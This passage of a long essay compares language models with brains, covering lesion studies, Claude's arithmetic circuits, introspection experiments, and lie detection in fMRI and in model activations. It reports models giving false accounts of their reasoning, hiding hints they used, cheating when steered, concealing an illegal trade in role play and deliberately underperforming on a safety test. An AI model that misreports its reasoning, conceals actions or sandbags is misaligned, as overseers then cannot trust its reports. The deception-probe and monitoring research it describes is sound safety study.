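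*Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) compares the errors of language models with those of patients with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. A patient shown a picture of a sheep might say "goat", an error of meaning, or "sheeb", an error of sound. The team used records from 214 patients who had named pictures and 184 who had completed sentences.

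They first trained regressions to estimate where a patient's brain was damaged from how often the patient made each type of error. This worked moderately well, explaining at most 26 per cent of the variation in damage to any one region. They then damaged a model with 13 billion parameters that can process images. In one of its 40 layers at a time, they changed a random selection of weights according to

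w′ = w × (1 + ε)

where ε is a random number that is usually larger when the intended damage is more severe. The model took the same two tests as the patients, and the team fed its error rates into the regressions to get an imaginary brain lesion.

Finally, they averaged the real lesions of the five patients whose errors most resembled the model's. The imaginary lesion resembled this average more than it resembled random patients' lesions in 67 per cent of the picture-naming conditions and 68 per cent of the sentence-completion conditions. Chance would give about half in each case.

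This result is weaker evidence about the model than it seems. The regressions were fitted to these patients' errors and brain damage, so given any plausible set of error rates, even randomly generated ones, they should produce a lesion like those of patients with similar rates. A fair null model would run invented error rates through the same steps. Fridriksson and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. When the model made mostly errors of meaning, the regressions placed the damage in brain pathways associated with meaning, but that association may have come from the patient data.

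Some findings about the model do not depend on the regressions. Errors of meaning were most common after damage to the middle layers, roughly the 8th to the 20th, while damage to the first five layers had little effect. Errors of sound were much rarer than in patients, probably because the model builds answers from tokens and does not have to put speech sounds in order. After severe damage the model gave no answer, apparently because its whole output had collapsed, whereas a patient who gives no answer is often still searching for the word.

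The team proposes a better test that starts from the patients. If patients who confuse meanings consistently matched damage to one set of layers, and patients who confuse sounds matched damage to another, the model would have a division of labour like the brain's. Two of the researchers have stakes in companies that hold patents on the method, which is another reason to want other groups to run the test.

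Compensation complicates any such comparison. The patients had lived with their injuries for a long time, so their errors reflect both the damage and the recovery. A damaged model's weights don't change, but its remaining parts may immediately take over the functions of the missing ones, as earlier experiments found. Fridriksson and colleagues cite work in which models kept their scores on a well-known test of knowledge after losing 40 per cent of their layers, though they got steadily worse at predicting text. A part can therefore seem useless on one test but matter on another. Two systems may also make the same errors either because they lost the same function or because they compensated in different ways.

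### Whether capable networks converge

Networks could resemble brains for a more general reason. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that models converge on one statistical picture of the world as they become more capable, even if some learn from text and others from images. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a single reality behind appearances. If it is true, and brains converge on the same picture, the concepts of very capable machines might be less alien than the machines' origins suggest.

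Researchers test for convergence by showing two networks the same items and comparing which items each network treats as similar. But the measured similarity can also rise simply because the networks are larger. Pierucci and colleagues report that Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected for this and found much weaker evidence that the networks arrange items alike overall, though they still matched on which items are close neighbours. Gröger and colleagues called their revised hypothesis the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

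In a toy example, one network places dog at 0 on a line, wolf at 1, car at 10 and lorry at 11. Another places dog at 0, wolf at 1, lorry at 3 and car at 4. Both put the dog beside the wolf and the car beside the lorry. But the animals are much farther from the vehicles in the first network, and the vehicle closest to the dog is the car in the first and the lorry in the second.

The revision seems better supported, since the correction removes a known source of false similarity. Language models and brains still have a good deal in common after it. Many everyday judgements depend on which things are most alike, and a system that groups wolves with dogs would not seem alien in conversation. The disagreements might appear when a system compares things that are much less alike, for example when it has to decide whether an unfamiliar situation is more like a game or a threat.

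Neither version implies that people could understand what the networks have in common. Two networks could converge on a distinction for which people have no concept, as Pierucci and colleagues point out. According to a related proposal, features shared by many separately trained networks are the most likely to match human brain responses. Shared features would also be a useful place to look for unfamiliar concepts, because a feature that appears in many networks but in no brain recording would be harder to dismiss as an accident of training.

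### What a resemblance to the brain implies

A language model may predict brain activity because it works like the brain, or because both respond to the same sentences. Anything that processes English well has to register which words are rare, which belong together and what the sentence is about. In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery*, Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth similarly argue that language models fit brain data because they discover features useful for many purposes, and that the fit does not show that the brain is also trying to predict the next word.

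Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) review the field in *Linguistics and Human Brain* and take a similar view. They treat successful prediction as evidence that models capture some of the dimensions that matter to human language, but ask for evidence about behaviour, timing, causes and biology before anyone claims that models and brains share a mechanism. That seems the right reading of the brain scores, particularly after the reanalyses.

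We can still learn about people from models that don't work as people do. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, distinguish explaining how something could possibly happen from explaining how it actually happens. Some linguists have argued that nobody could learn grammar from examples alone without inborn rules. A network that learns grammar this way is a counterexample, however it works internally. To explain how children actually learn, its internal steps would also have to correspond to the brain's, and Suzuki and Sugawara think current models fall short. They note that a large model may learn from thousands of times as many words as a child hears.

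Even if a language model perfectly matched the brain's language network, most of the question about alien minds would remain open. The model could process sentences much as we do and still want things that no person would want. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) draws on evidence that human language depends on a dedicated network. People who lose much of that network to a stroke can keep their other abilities, including their plans and their sense of what matters to them. What makes a mind human must therefore depend heavily on other parts of the brain.

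A poor match would be just as inconclusive, because brain scores compare patterns of activity, and two systems can follow the same procedure on very different hardware. A cash register, for example, can add with gears or with transistors. To find out whether a model and a person reach an answer by the same steps, researchers would have to work out the steps each one takes on a particular task.

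## How Claude adds two numbers and how it says it does

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, added 36 and 59 without writing out any working. The model reached 95 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with an exact last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

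### Two paths to 95

One path estimates the sum from the numbers' approximate sizes. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other path uses only the last digits. A feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Claude has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits, as many people have. Together, the two results give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

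Neither path carries a 1. At school, we would add 36 and 59 by adding the 3 and 5 to get 8, then adding the carried 1 to get 9. Claude gets the 9 from its estimate of 92, because the closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. This works only if the estimate is within 5 of the right answer. Rounding both numbers to the nearest ten isn't accurate enough, because it gives 100, which is as close to 105 as to 95.

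To learn what each feature responded to, the researchers gave Claude 10,000 sums, covering every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts without sums. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Claude had to predict the year. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does arithmetic and that Claude had not just memorised a list of sums.

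### How the researchers traced the steps

Since single neurons are hard to interpret, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for Claude's, called a transcoder, with 30 million features, few of which are active at once. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it imitates what the neurons do to their input, so it can show how some features produce others. For each prompt, the team copied the attention patterns from the real model and added a correction for whatever the substitute got wrong. With these held fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is roughly

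effect of A on B = activation of A × strength of the connection from A to B

The researchers draw these effects as a graph, remove the weak ones and group related features by hand.

Since the graph describes the substitute model, the researchers check it by changing the real one. For example, Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph includes an intermediate step for Texas. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento".

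The method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and the published examples come from these successes. Even in these cases, it captures only a small part of what the model does and doesn't explain the attention patterns. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says people need a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of only tens of words. A strange procedure would be more likely to be among the other three-quarters, since people tend to find familiar explanations satisfying.

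### Sums on a clock face

Researchers had already traced arithmetic in much smaller networks. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a network they had trained only to add on a clock with 113 hours. On an ordinary clock, five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. The network had learned to turn numbers into angles and add the angles. On the ordinary clock, 9 is 270 degrees round the dial and 5 is 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock.

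The network stored each angle as a sine and a cosine, and combined them using identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

Nobody had given the network these identities. Later that year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some similar networks used a different procedure, which starts by averaging the two positions on the dial. So even tiny networks can learn the same task in different ways.

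Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found the clock procedure in three mid-sized language models. These models represent numbers along a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. A simplified helix, with one turn for every ten numbers, would put the number n at

(n, cos 36n°, sin 36n°)

The first entry grows with the number, while the other two go round a circle and return to the same place every ten numbers. On this circle, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. The angles add up to 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180, and 180 degrees is where all the numbers ending in 5 are. The helices in real models combine several circles, and Kantamneni and Tegmark confirmed through interventions that the models use these helices to add.

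A helix represents both the size of a number and its last digit, which are what Claude's paths compute. But Lindsey and colleagues describe a table of memorised digit pairs rather than a rotation. Either the models differ, or the two teams have described similar mechanisms in different terms.

### Alien, or only unlike school

People also have something like this split between rough and exact arithmetic. In 1991 Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen described a man with brain damage who rejected badly wrong sums, such as 2 + 2 = 9, but often accepted sums that were only slightly wrong. He had largely lost exact arithmetic but kept a sense of size. Healthy people use this sense when they add 36 and 59 on paper, get 85 and feel that it is too small. But they mostly use it to check an answer they have worked out another way, whereas Claude uses it to produce the answer.

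Claude's method is not alien in the strongest sense, because anyone can learn it in a minute. To add 47 and 28, a person can estimate that the sum is near 77, work out that it must end in 5, and conclude that it is 75. The helix is less like human mental arithmetic, but someone who can read a clock can follow it. Claude is unusual in that it estimates the sum and works out the last digit at the same time, and nobody taught it to do either.

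### People who explain what they did not do

Claude's claim that it carried the 1 was false. Lindsey and colleagues traced how it got 95 in the conversation where it made this claim, and found the same features as before. Nothing in Claude's training required its explanation to match its method. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do sums internally without such examples.

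Children can misreport their arithmetic in a similar way. In 1998 Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern gave children problems such as 18 + 5 − 5, which need no calculation because the 5s cancel. Many started answering too quickly to have added and subtracted but said they had, so they were using the shortcut before they could report it.

The classic evidence about adults comes from a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. They asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings, which were identical. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it.

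In another of their experiments, students judged a job applicant and said which facts about her had influenced them. Their answers mostly had little to do with the real influences, and were close to the guesses of outsiders who had read only a brief description of the situation. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour with the same general theories they would apply to anyone else's. They thought people can often say what they are thinking about, but are much worse at saying what process led them to it.

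Some split-brain patients give even clearer examples. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes cut the main bundle of fibres between the brain's two halves. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient two pictures at once, so that the left half of his brain saw a chicken's claw and the right half saw a snowy scene. He then pointed to related pictures, choosing a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left, which the right half controls. Asked why he chose the shovel, he said that you need one to clean out the chicken shed. He answered without hesitation, although the left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, had not seen the snow.

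So people also give false accounts of their own workings, usually without lying. Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders also suggests testing whether a model can describe itself more accurately than another system could from the same evidence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, reports mixed results. Felix Binder and colleagues found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did better than a different model trained on the same behaviour. But when Siyuan Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, a model's answers matched its own word probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

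### When a model writes out its reasoning

Claude explained its sum after giving the answer. Reasoning models write their steps first, which should make the steps more trustworthy because the model reads them as it continues. In Anthropic's experiments, the written steps sometimes matched what Claude had computed. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it had used the square root of 64, and its activations contained that step. But when asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. If a user suggested an answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to it.

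Other researchers have tested this on many questions by planting a hint in the prompt and checking whether it changes the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that models used such hints but acknowledged them in their written reasoning less than half the time. In a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in about 39 per cent.

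These tests probably show written reasoning at its least reliable, because a model can copy a hinted answer without needing any of the steps it writes. When a problem is too long to solve in one pass through the network, the model has to store intermediate results in the text, and changing them should change the answer. Those steps are better evidence of how the model reached the answer, although they can still omit why it chose one approach over another.

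### What a model believes about bananas

A model may also lack a single set of beliefs to report. The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"*, citing *MIT Technology Review*, describes an Anthropic finding that Claude uses separate mechanisms to know that bananas are yellow and to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. Anthropic's Josh Batson compares a model that contradicts itself to a book in which pizza is the best food on one page and pasta is the best on another, so that it would make little sense to ask what the book really thinks.

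If the mechanisms are separate, then asking Claude whether a statement is true does not directly test the knowledge it uses to describe a banana. Their outputs will normally agree, because training on accurate text rewards both, but damage or further training could change one without changing the other. A probe trained on true and false statements would have the same limitation.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes later experiments that deliberately produced a similar split. They used a small set of patterns, each linked to a word that Claude is in a position to say. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it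 wrote fluent Spanish. Whether Claude still "believed" the text was Spanish depends on whether belief is judged by its answers about the passage or by how it continued it.

Batson's book comparison goes too far, however. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the same way, Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency all changed to match, whereas changing one page of a book leaves the others as they were. Claude seems to use some beliefs in many tasks and others in only one, so researchers should check a belief in several ways before they say that the model holds it, as they would need to with a person who says that flying is safe but refuses to board a plane.

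### Asking Claude about an injected thought

A model's report about itself is hard to check without knowing what is happening inside the model. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Anthropic's Jack Lindsey addressed this by adding known patterns to a model's activations. To make the patterns, he recorded the activations as the model was about to answer "Tell me about" each of 50 words, and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind, added one of the patterns, and asked whether it noticed anything and what the thought was about.

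Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the right concept in about 20 per cent of trials when the injection was at the best strength and about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials with no injection, neither it nor the other publicly released Claude models claimed to notice one. A model with a true false-alarm rate above 3 per cent would have less than a 5 per cent chance of completing 100 trials without a false alarm. The same injections did not make the model answer "yes" to unrelated questions. In the successful trials, it reported the thought before it had written anything that would have given the concept away.

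The ability depended heavily on the question. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the injections, 2 of 50 trials suggested introspection.

In a related experiment, Lindsey asked Claude for the first word that came to mind on reading a sentence, but wrote Claude's reply himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". Claude usually said afterwards that the word had been an accident. If he had injected the pattern for "bread" into its activations before the reply, Claude was more likely to say it had meant the word. Injecting the pattern after the reply had no such effect, so Claude was evidently consulting its earlier state. But in the published examples, the same answers also included an invented reason for having thought of the word, much like the split-brain patient's explanation of the shovel.

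### Noticing that something is odd

Other researchers soon repeated the main experiment on models that anyone can download. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two of the largest. At the best layer, Qwen detected 54 per cent of injections and the other model 32 per cent, with no false alarms in 80 control trials. But neither named the right concept more than 14 per cent of the time at any layer. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it answered "apple" three times out of four.

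Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models can detect that something is unusual but cannot identify it. They think a model often names the injected concept correctly only because the injection still makes it more likely to talk about that concept. Correct naming fell sharply when they stopped injecting before the reply. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's picture of people who notice something real and then make up the details. Some of the detection was also doubtful, since at one setting the injected Qwen model said 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

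*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how one Google model detects an injected concept. The model has features that favour the answer "no" by default. An injection activates earlier features that suppress these, so the model can answer "yes". Naming the concept depends on largely different mechanisms in later layers. The model learned when to answer "no" during its later training. Before that, it reported noticing a thought in 42 per cent of trials with no injection, about as often as in trials with one.

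*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) makes the most serious objection to Lindsey's experiment. In that experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they changed only the prompt, for example by telling the model it was obsessed with a certain topic. Two models that had done well on the original test often reported these changes as injected thoughts. Even when offered "the text was manipulated" as a third possible answer, the models could not reliably tell altered text from altered activations.

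They also doubt that even a perfect score would prove introspection in the strong sense, which requires the model to represent facts about its own representations. A simple program could be right every time by printing "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became unusually large, without examining any thought.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) gives a more favourable reading. Its experiments changed internal components that affect whether a model reports an injection and where in the text it says the injection happened. This suggests that the model processes information about its internal state before it answers, which the paper argues is enough for a functional kind of self-monitoring.

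The disagreement is partly about what to call introspection. Singh and colleagues found that a model can correctly report that something is odd while misidentifying its source, which matters more to anyone who wants to rely on the reports. Their experiment doesn't settle what Claude can do, because they could not alter the activations of the Claude models that Lindsey had tested.

Later evidence from Claude suggests that the naming is not always a guess. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the full study behind the Spanish experiment, researchers injected a concept only while Claude was reading the question, and Claude named the right one in most trials. The study also explains why Claude may find it hard to report much of what happens in its network. The patterns linked to words made up only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation in Claude's representation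 of a concept. When Claude had silently chosen something, such as a sport, replacing these patterns with those for another sport put the new sport among its five most likely answers 59 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent when researchers replaced the rest of the representation.

This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's distinction between what people are thinking about and how they came to think it. When researchers told Claude to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, patterns for "nine" and then "seven" appeared. Claude may be able to report the numbers it reaches without having access to the process that produces them, which would fit its mistaken account of how it added 36 and 59.

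### How much weight a model's own account can bear

A model's account of its reasons is a useful hypothesis to test, but it isn't proof. Accounts of a concept the model is using deserve more trust than accounts of the procedure that led to an answer. Reports that something is present also deserve more trust than reports that nothing is.

Lindsey's figures show why a denial is worth so little. Suppose he injects a thought in half of all trials, Opus 4.1 reports 20 per cent of them correctly, and it otherwise says that it noticed nothing. After a denial, the chance that he had injected a thought is

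(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.44

The denial has lowered the probability of an injection only from 50 per cent to 44. A report of an injection would be much stronger evidence in this experiment, but less so if injections were rare. If only 1 trial in 100 contained an injection and the false alarm rate were 3 per cent, the highest plausible rate given the control trials, only about 6 per cent of the reports would be true.

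Denials may also be a habit learned in training. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, removing the pattern that makes the Google model refuse requests raised its detection rate from 11 to 64 per cent, but the model also gave false alarms in 7 per cent of control trials. The wording of the prompt matters too. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that giving one Llama model a document about introspection cut its accuracy from 75 to 38 per cent, while a similar document raised a Qwen model's accuracy.

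Training can improve these reports. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) taught small models to say which sentence in a text the researchers had altered internally. Companies might use the same method to train models to explain their reasons, but they seldom know the true reasons, so they would reward whatever sounded plausible. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) likewise argues that, without a known change to compare with, a test gives a true report and a convincing false one the same score.

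In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) offer a way to check a model's report about itself without already knowing the answer. They trained models to make choices for invented characters, each with hidden preferences, but not to describe those preferences. With enough training, some models came to describe them accurately. In these models, the parts of the network that influenced the choices were also more likely to influence the descriptions. Claude's explanation that it carried the 1 would presumably fail such a test, because the features that produced 95 had little to do with the explanation. So far the method has worked only in this narrow setting, with preferences that the researchers had chosen.

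## Lie detectors and text decoders for brains and models

People and language models sometimes cannot say how they reached an answer, and both may lie. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of deception in people's brain activity and models' activations, so that they don't have to rely on what the person or model says. They have also built decoders that turn both into text. The work on brains began earlier, and most of its difficulties have reappeared in the work on models.

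### Lies in the scanner

fMRI lie detection relies on the idea that lying takes more effort than telling the truth, because a liar has to hold back one answer and supply another. Researchers scan people while they give true and false answers, then look for areas that are more active during the lies. In *Sex, Lies and fMRI*, for example, volunteers answered 120 yes-or-no questions, half about themselves and half about general knowledge. Before each question, the screen told them whether to lie.

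A related method, the concealed information test, tests for recognition. An examiner might show a suspect the murder weapon among several similar objects, and only someone who knew which one the killer used should respond to it differently.

According to *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, most fMRI studies found that parts of the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, were more active when people lied or concealed something. But even studies with similar procedures failed to replicate one another fully. The studies also mostly reported group averages, and a difference between averages may be too small to show whether a particular person is lying.

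Steven Laken, whose company Cephos sold fMRI lie detection, told a US court in 2010 that the method had been 86 to 97 per cent accurate in studies of individuals. But in a 2009 study he co-wrote, the test flagged every volunteer who had taken part in a staged crime and also about two-thirds of those who had not.

The laboratory figures also depend on people cooperating. In 2011 Giorgio Ganis and colleagues scanned people who were concealing something they knew, and identified every one of them from activity in the prefrontal cortex. Accuracy on the same kind of test fell to 33 per cent among people who had learned a simple countermeasure. The test compares a person's responses to different items, so anyone who can alter some of those responses can make it less accurate.

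The setting may matter too. *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector* points out that a suspect may react to a questioner who clearly expects guilt, and the analyst's choices can also affect the result. In one experiment described in *Deception research today*, the brain's responses to lies and truths differed more when people believed a lie detector was switched on. A real interrogation could therefore make lies easier or harder to detect than in a laboratory, and laboratory studies alone can't show which.

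Laken was testifying in *United States v. Semrau*. Lorne Semrau, a psychologist whose companies provided psychiatric care in nursing homes, was accused of defrauding Medicare and other health insurers. Laken scanned him twice, once for each set of accusations, and the results suggested he was truthful about one set and deceptive about the other. Laken attributed the deceptive result to tiredness, repeated that scan with shorter questions, and concluded that Semrau was telling the truth.

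The judge refused to admit the evidence. Nobody knew the method's error rate outside the laboratory, and most scientists in the field did not accept it for use in court. Laken also conceded that he could judge only whether Semrau had been truthful overall, not whether he had answered any particular question truthfully. The prosecution had not known about the scans until they were over. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2012.

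### What an active brain area implies

Even a perfect recording of the prefrontal cortex would not prove that someone is lying, because the same areas are active in many other demanding tasks. Concluding from their activity that someone is lying is a reverse inference. In 2006 the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack estimated how strongly activity in Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe long associated with speech, supports the inference that a person is processing language. He used a database of brain-imaging experiments to count how often the area was active in comparisons that involved language and in those that did not.

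| Type of comparison | Broca's area active | Broca's area not active |
|---|---|---|
| Involved language | 166 | 703 |
| Did not involve language | 199 | 2,154 |

Broca's area was active in 19 per cent of the language comparisons (166 out of 869) and 8.5 per cent of the others (199 out of 2,353). Suppose a researcher starts out thinking it equally likely that a task involves language or doesn't. After seeing activity in Broca's area, the probability of language is

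0.19 / (0.19 + 0.085) = 0.69

So the activity is evidence of language, but only weak evidence. The same calculation works from any starting point if we use odds:

odds after = odds before × P(active | process) / P(active | no process)

For Broca's area the final ratio is about 2.3. Someone who first put the chance that language was involved at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9, should raise it only to about 20 per cent.

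We would need to know this ratio before treating Claude's "desperate" vector as an alarm. Steering towards desperation made the model cheat, which shows the effect of adding the vector, but a monitor has to infer from an active vector that the model is about to cheat. The same vector is also active when a user is desperate or when Claude is writing about a desperate character. If that happens often, an active vector would be weak evidence of upcoming cheating.

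### Training a probe on deception

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested probes designed to detect deception in Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B. They trained the probes on two main sets of examples. One paired true scientific statements with an instruction to be honest or dishonest. The other contained short role-play scenarios in which a character had a reason to tell the truth or to deceive someone. Each probe learned a weight for every activation in one layer, and an answer's score was the average across its tokens.

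The team then tried the probes in situations less like the training. In one, the model played a stock trader who traded on an illegal tip and then hid this from the manager. In another, it deliberately did badly on a safety test. The researchers measured success by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The best probe scored between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of ordinary chats, it caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive answers.

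These results are impressive, but Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still judged the probes too weak to serve as a robust defence. The first training set shows one reason for caution. Every statement in it is true, and each appears with both an instruction to be honest and an instruction to be dishonest. The probe is therefore trained to distinguish a model told to be honest from one told to be dishonest, and has to generalise from that to telling truths from lies.

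Later researchers tested such probes on a wider range of lies. Liars' Bench, which Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, contains 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models, in seven datasets. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) recounts that the best detector overall was another language model that read only the transcript. But it failed on a dataset about hazardous subjects, where the truth of an answer depended on what the model knew. A reader can't tell from the transcript whether "I don't know" is true. Among the detectors tried, only a probe trained on the benchmark itself caught those lies, and no one would have such training data for a new kind of lie.

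*The Geometry of Lies* tries to fill this gap by making a model deny knowledge in two situations, one where it knows the answer and one where nobody could. It uses the difference in the model's activations as a signal of hidden knowledge. This is a sensible control because the model can use the same words for both denials. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) makes a related criticism of older honesty tests, which often counted an answer against a model without establishing whether it was deceptive or ignorant.

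### Role, obedience or intent

A lie-detection probe might respond to the topic of deception rather than to deception itself. It would then flag a model's honest explanation of how a swindler gained a victim's trust. A probe might also respond to the role a model is playing. An actor who says on stage that the Earth is flat is not lying, but it is unclear whether a model given the same lines should count as lying.

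Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful test of this problem in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had three models answer factual questions both as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 characters who would get the facts wrong, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a loyal Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the assistant would normally say, because a false answer can mislead a user whatever the reason for it.

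Most of the earlier probes the team tried could separate the characters' false answers from the assistant's true ones. But the true answers all followed the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The team therefore put the true and false answers after the same prompt, the one that set up the character. They also added a test where the false answer obeyed an instruction and the true one did not. For example, the model was told to put the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, then given either "(13)" or "[11]".

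The table gives AUROCs for some of the probes in Llama-3.3-70B. A value below 0.5 means the probe tended to rate the false answers as more honest than the true ones.

| What the probe was trained on | Different prompts | Same character prompt | False answer obeys instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Role-play scenarios (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
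| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to one prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Simple facts, some with orders to answer wrongly (von Klinski) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

One could defend the low scores in the third column. If a flat-earther says that the Earth is round, the statement is insincere from the character's point of view, and a probe that tracks the character's beliefs will classify it that way. The last column is harder to defend, because no character is involved and 7 + 6 is 13 from any point of view. The probes had apparently learned to treat disobedience as dishonesty. Models are trained both to be truthful and to follow instructions, so the two usually occur together, and the probes' training included nothing that separated them.

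The new probe passed because von Klinski and colleagues trained it partly on examples in which a model was ordered to answer wrongly, so its perfect score on obedience is unsurprising. Its success with the characters is better evidence because it had not trained on them. The researchers expect other confusions to turn up. In one Google model, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all their tests for specific confusions but still scored 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

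Experiments on people have much the same weakness. When volunteers lie because a screen tells them to, the experimenter knows the answer is false, so nobody is deceived. A difference in their brain activity may reflect the effort of giving a wrong answer on request. A lie detector should detect attempts to make someone believe something false, but neither kind of training example includes many such attempts.

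### When deception is rare

A probe that did detect the right thing would still produce many false alarms if deception was rare. Suppose it catches 95 per cent of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones, roughly the figures that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported. Suppose also that one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, an invented rate. Then 100,000 answers would include 100 deceptive ones, of which the probe would flag 95. It would also flag 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. The share of flagged answers that are deceptive is

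95 / (95 + 999) = 0.087

or about 9 per cent. This is Poldrack's calculation with better evidence and a worse starting point. The flag multiplies the odds of deception by 95, compared with 2.3 for Broca's area, but the odds began at 1 to 999.

Such a flag can still be useful. Someone looking for the 100 deceptive answers would read 1,094 answers instead of 100,000 and miss only five. The flag would be much less suitable for punishing a user or shutting down a model automatically, because more than nine in ten flags would be wrong.

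A second check with the same error rates would raise the share to about 90 per cent if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. If two probes both flag role play as lying, the second adds little. A person reading the transcript is more likely to make different mistakes from a probe, but can't tell whether a denial of knowledge is true. The 1 per cent rate of false alarms also came from ordinary chats, and it might be far higher on a website for writing crime fiction.

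### Turning brain activity into sentences

A probe can detect only what its makers chose to look for, while a decoder that produced text could in principle reveal something nobody was looking for. In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin built a text decoder for fMRI recordings. Three people each spent about 16 hours in a scanner listening to spoken stories, and the team used the recordings to predict how each person's brain would respond to any given words.

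To decode a new recording, the system used a language model (an early relative of ChatGPT) to generate several possible continuations of a sentence. It predicted the brain response to each, kept the candidates whose predictions best matched the recording, and repeated the process to add more words. This guess-and-check method suits fMRI because each scan mixes the responses to many words, so the system could not have decoded them one at a time.

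The decoder recovered the gist far more often than the exact words. When a participant heard a speaker say she did not have her driver's licence yet, the decoder rendered this as her not having even started to learn to drive. It also produced recognisable accounts of stories that participants only imagined telling and of silent films they watched.

The decoder needed a cooperative subject at every stage. Training it required a person to lie still in a scanner and listen for 16 hours, which nobody could be forced to do, and a decoder trained on one person did little better than chance on another. It also failed when participants deliberately resisted it. Tang and Huth later cut a new person's scanner time to about an hour by aligning that person's responses with those of people already scanned, but the person still had to be willing.

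When the decoder failed, its output still read like English because the language model supplied the grammar regardless of what the scanner recorded. Someone reading only the output could not tell that it was unrelated to the person's thoughts. The team discovered the failure by comparing the output with the real stories.

### A round trip from activations to text and back

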